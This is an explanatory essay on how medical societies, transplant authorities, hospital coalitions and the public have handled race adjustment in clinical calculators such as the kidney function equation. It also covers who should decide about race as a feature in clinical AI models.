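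The easiest option was to delete the coefficient and leave the rest of the equation unchanged, as many hospitals had done. In CKD-EPI's tests, this lowered the share of Black participants placed in the correct stage of disease from 63% to 59%, while the refitted equation placed 62% correctly. The task force also considered 12 approaches that did not use race, but seven came from populations with no Black participants.

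Members disagreed about some of the options. Healio reports that they did not seek a unified vote on every issue, though Powe says they all supported the final recommendation. Confidentiality probably helped people speak freely, but it also means outsiders can't tell how close the decision was. Inker and Powe both belonged to the group that developed the recommended equation, so they helped judge their own work. Some overlap was probably unavoidable because few people know enough to build such an equation, but a separate panel could have made the final comparison.

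### Other societies and the transplant network

The American Thoracic Society was more open about disagreement and published the objections of the three workshop participants who opposed its new lung equation. It also acknowledged that patients' views were missing. The American Heart Association's working group ruled out race before anyone had fitted its equations. The International Osteoporosis Foundation and the Society of Thoracic Surgeons kept race and argued that removing it would be unfair to the patients other societies wanted to protect by removing it. So whether a calculator uses race has depended partly on which society is responsible for it.

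Unlike these societies, the transplant network could force hospitals to comply. Obayemi and colleagues describe how its board voted to end race-based estimates for transplant candidates. The task force had already recommended an equation, so the network did not have to resolve the scientific question. It still had to decide who should move up the waiting list, where moving one patient up can delay another, and it invited public comment on the corrections to waiting time.

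### Hospital coalitions in New York and Philadelphia

New York City's health department set up the Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms in 2021. As its name suggests, the coalition had already decided that race should be removed from these algorithms, and it worked to get hospitals to act. The NYC Health Department's *NYC Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms (CERCA) Program Evaluation* (2025) covers the first two years. The department recruited hospital leaders, and each health system promised to end race adjustment in at least one of three calculators, for kidney function, lung function or vaginal birth after caesarean. Ten systems were taking part by the end, and they formed 16 teams.

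All six systems working on the kidney equation adopted the race-free version, but only one of the three working on lung function had changed its equation in at least one hospital. Some spirometers had the old equations built in, and hospitals serving poor patients struggled to pay for new ones. Two systems also waited for the American Thoracic Society to change its recommendation. Meanwhile, the coalition lobbied the society through meetings and an open letter. The health department, which is assessing its own project, says this pressure compelled the society to act. The pressure probably helped, but the society also had its own review of the evidence.

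None of the seven caesarean teams still used the race-based calculator, but only three had added the new version to their records software. Two discouraged doctors from using it at all, and the group turned to improving conversations with patients, an option the national bodies had not offered.

Residents and students again helped start the changes. Patients became involved late, and only 44% of the teams submitted a plan for involving them, while 81% submitted a plan for evaluating results. One clinician needed several visits to persuade a patient that a lower kidney estimate could benefit her. The department has since set up community advisory boards.

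Seun Ross, director of health equity at the insurer Independence Blue Cross, began a similar effort in Philadelphia in 2023. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*, a summary from an organisation of nurse leaders, reports that 12 health systems agreed to stop using race in four algorithms. It also reports that 721 patients moved onto or up the kidney transplant list and that 63 of them received kidneys in 2023. But the transplant network required every programme to correct waiting times that year, so many of these patients would probably have moved up anyway.

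### Calculators that nobody has reviewed

Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite a database of at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity, and national bodies have publicly reconsidered only some of them. In a brief for the California Health Care Foundation, the nonprofit Digital Medicine Society describes the rest as a "long tail" of lesser-known tools in records software, laboratory ranges and departmental protocols. Nobody in California keeps a full list. Clinicians, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers each control part of the system, so each can reasonably say that changing these tools is up to someone else.

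The brief recommends that health systems list their race-based tools and assess the harm each one does. It also recommends that a statewide body pass the findings to specialty societies and get vendors and insurers to follow common standards. In *Together To Catalyze Change*, the Council of Medical Specialty Societies announced a national alliance, Encoding Equity, with a similar plan to coordinate reviews. Both proposals would improve coordination, but neither gives anyone the power to order a change.

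### What patients and the public say

*Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* (Diao, Movva and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,750 American adults in September 2024 through the polling company YouGov. The researchers recruited extra Asian, Black and Hispanic participants and weighted the results to represent the country. *Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine* (Adibi, Sadatsafavi and colleagues) surveyed 994 adults in 43 countries in January 2026. The table compares both with a small survey of American lung specialists, using figures that Adibi and Sadatsafavi report.

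| Respondents | Subject | For using race | For leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,750 US adults | Doctors' decisions in general | 79.8% | 20.1% |
| 994 adults in 43 countries | Lung function equations | 40.0% | 28.2% |
| 66 US lung specialists | Lung function equations | 9% | 64% |

The first row probably overstates support for using race. In it, 79.8% of respondents preferred that their doctor use all available information, including race, and few people want a doctor to ignore information. They might have answered differently if asked whether a laboratory should adjust a Black patient's test result. When the multinational survey asked about particular calculators, more respondents preferred the version with race than the race-free version each time, but never a majority (between 40.0% and 47.6%).

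The multinational sample consisted of volunteers from an online research platform, with quotas for sex and for ten racial and ethnic groups. Their median age was 32, so few had probably faced a decision about dialysis or heart surgery. Of these volunteers, 75.3% were comfortable with race as a predictor and only 47.1% with a postcode, yet the heart association replaced race with a postcode index. But the question was about a hypothetical cancer calculator, and a higher cancer risk usually leads to more care, whereas the kidney coefficient could delay it.

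The results were similar across racial groups and among people who reported racism in their own health care. This suggests, more strongly than the overall percentages do, that the answers do not just reflect the views of people with little at stake. Someone can accept the use of race in principle and still object to the category they would be put in, and many respondents felt that the racial categories did not represent them well, from 22.1% for the fracture calculator to 42.9% for the heart calculator.

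When asked to suppose that a clinician had explained why a calculator used race, 87.9% of respondents were comfortable with it. This finding supports using race only if the explanation is true. For years, a doctor explaining the kidney coefficient would have told patients, falsely, that Black people have more muscle. The claim was still on the National Kidney Foundation's website in October 2021, after the foundation's own task force had finished its work.

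The lung specialists' answers are uncertain by about 12 percentage points because so few answered, but the difference between their answers and the public's is too large to be chance. Their society had also recommended the averaged equation in 2023, so some may simply have been following its guidance.

Qualitative studies can bring out concerns that a survey may miss, though they can't show how common those concerns are. *Awareness of racial and ethnic bias and potential solutions to address bias* (Jain, Brooks and Alford, 2023) analysed the views of 42 individuals and organisations. An insurer said it used algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business", including marketing. An academic organisation warned that a score for organ failure mispredicted deaths in a way that could divert resources from Black patients. The patients interviewed about the caesarean calculator had more personal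 complaints, because a score had affected how their doctors treated them. People's answers to a hypothetical question may not predict how they will feel when a score affects their own care.

### Medical societies and fairness research

Adibi and Sadatsafavi also checked whether medical societies had used research on algorithmic fairness. They searched the references of seven documents behind the changes to the kidney, lung, heart, caesarean and fracture calculators. None cited a paper from the main conference on algorithmic fairness or a major machine-learning conference, and none cited the proof that fairness criteria conflict or the study of the care-management algorithm that predicted cost.

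Papers from the fairness conference also rarely cited leading medical journals, which received only 519 (1.32%) of the 39,203 citations in 515 papers between 2022 and 2024. This count excludes general journals such as *Science*, which published the cost study, so it somewhat understates the contact between the fields.

The societies may have decided well despite the missing citations. Lung specialists had arrived at the idea of sufficiency on their own. But they would have learned from the impossibility result that a score suited to the clinic could not also equalise pass rates for jobs. The kidney task force might likewise have noticed that "no disproportionate bias" can mean more than one thing.

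### What makes a procedure fair

In 1997 the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a test for health decisions where reasonable people disagree about values. They called it accountability for reasonableness and originally meant it for insurers deciding which treatments to cover. It has four conditions. Decision-makers must publish their decisions and reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, and let people challenge decisions and have them revised. Someone must also make sure that all this happens.

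The San Francisco laboratory's change failed the first condition because most of the hospital's doctors did not know about it. The kidney task force did much better, publishing its evidence, values and options before deciding. The National Kidney Foundation's *Removing Race from Estimates of Kidney Function* invited health professionals to comment until the end of April 2021. But the task force finished its work that autumn, which left critics such as Williams with no obvious place to appeal. It also could not enforce its decision. The College of American Pathologists planned to ask the 6,000 to 7,000 laboratories in its surveys whether they had adopted the equation, which would identify those that had not but would not make them adopt it.

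The test applies to a procedure and can't guarantee a good result. Two committees could both pass it and reach opposite decisions about whether a fracture calculator should use race. It also doesn't specify who should sit on the committee, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

### Who could have the final say

Medical specialists are best placed to foresee consequences. Doctors also use kidney estimates to set drug doses, and Undark cites a study of 340 Black patients in which removing the coefficient could have led doctors to give too little chemotherapy, or none. Another study found that hospitals might turn away about 2% of the Black people they had previously accepted as living kidney donors. Few laypeople would have thought of either risk. But expertise in kidneys doesn't determine how to weigh a delayed transplant against too low a dose of chemotherapy, and specialists had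 accepted the muscle theory for two decades.

Affected patients live with the errors, and they can describe harms that no accuracy measure records, such as learning that a laboratory treated their blood differently because of their race. But it is hard to say who counts as affected. The kidney equation affects Black and non-Black patients, sometimes in opposite directions, and it influences drug doses for people who will never need a transplant. Both of the task force's patient members had already received kidneys. People whose disease went unnoticed until their kidneys failed have at least as much at stake, but they are harder to find.

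The public has a claim to a say because anyone may become a patient and most people help to pay for care. A large survey also includes people no committee would think to invite. But most Americans are not Black, so a majority could outvote the people a race coefficient affects most. Survey answers also change with the wording of the questions. A panel of ordinary people who hear evidence from both sides before deciding would be a better guide than a poll, though members who spend weeks on the subject may stop thinking like the public they represent.

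Regulators can make rules that bind everyone, and they have to answer to courts and elected governments. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* reports on a study in which American adults were more willing to choose medical AI if it had federal approval. But a regulator's policy can change with the government. In 2024, American officials required hospitals to look for tools that use race. Two years later, officials decided to end the disclosures that would have helped hospitals find them.

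Developers know their models best and are often the only people who can refit them. The company behind the cost algorithm helped remove most of its racial disparity after researchers pointed it out. But the company had also chosen cost as the target, and few outsiders get the access those researchers had. Runquist would put more responsibility on health system leaders, who decide which AI tools to buy, use and monitor. They can refuse a bad product, but a hospital that can't afford new spirometers probably lacks staff who can audit a neural network.

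The patient has the best claim to decide which features are acceptable when the decision affects nobody else. A woman deciding whether to attempt labour could see her estimate with and without race, or ask for no estimate. Many people would welcome such a choice. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 53% of American adults felt they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say.

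Individual choice fails when patients compete for something scarce. If each transplant candidate could pick an equation, everyone would pick the one that gave the lowest estimate of their kidney function, and nobody would gain an advantage. The choice may also matter most in these cases, since *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) found that using race may bring a more substantial benefit when predictions guide rationing.

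It therefore makes sense to divide the decision. Specialists could estimate how many people in each group an option would help or harm, and a panel with a much larger share of affected patients than the kidney task force's two in 14 could choose between the options. A regulator or a body like the transplant network would enforce the panel's choice wherever patients share a limited supply. Elsewhere, patients could opt out of it. The task force took a step towards this division by separating evidence from values, although the same 14 people judged both.

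### When nobody chose the feature

Such a procedure is slow. The kidney task force took about 10 months, so one committee working at that pace would need 35 years to review 42 calculators. The procedure also requires a list of options. The task force could list 26 because each was a known formula or a method that someone could specify. A student could find the race coefficient on a laboratory report and start a petition. But when an X-ray model or a language model has picked up race in training, there may be no coefficient to find and nobody who can give a reason for including it.

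Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026), in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, argue that removing race from a model is not enough, because biased historical data still influence it. A committee that voted to ban race as an input would therefore still have to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable, which tests a developer must run, and what happens if the tests are inconclusive, as they were for race in the chest X-ray models. These are also value judgements, but they concern a model's behaviour more than its inputs.

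When nobody has identified a feature, developers gain power over whether it is acceptable, because the most informative tests need the training data and the ability to retrain the model. Patients lose power, because doctors can't explain the feature's role to them, and most of the public's acceptance of race as a feature depended on an explanation. According to the Pew Research Center, 72% of American adults think it is extremely or very important that a provider tells them when it uses AI. Telling them is worthwhile, but they still wouldn't know whether the model relies on their race.

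A fair procedure first requires publishing the reasons for using a feature, which is impossible when there were none. A developer or hospital can instead publish the limits it set before testing, the results for each group, and who approved the model despite any remaining doubts. It would have to repeat this after each update, since retraining can change what a model relies on. If critics have to prove that a model relies on race, most models will stay in use, because outsiders can rarely run the tests. Hospitals may lose useful models if developers must instead prove that a model doesn't rely on race, because no current test can rule out every form of reliance.
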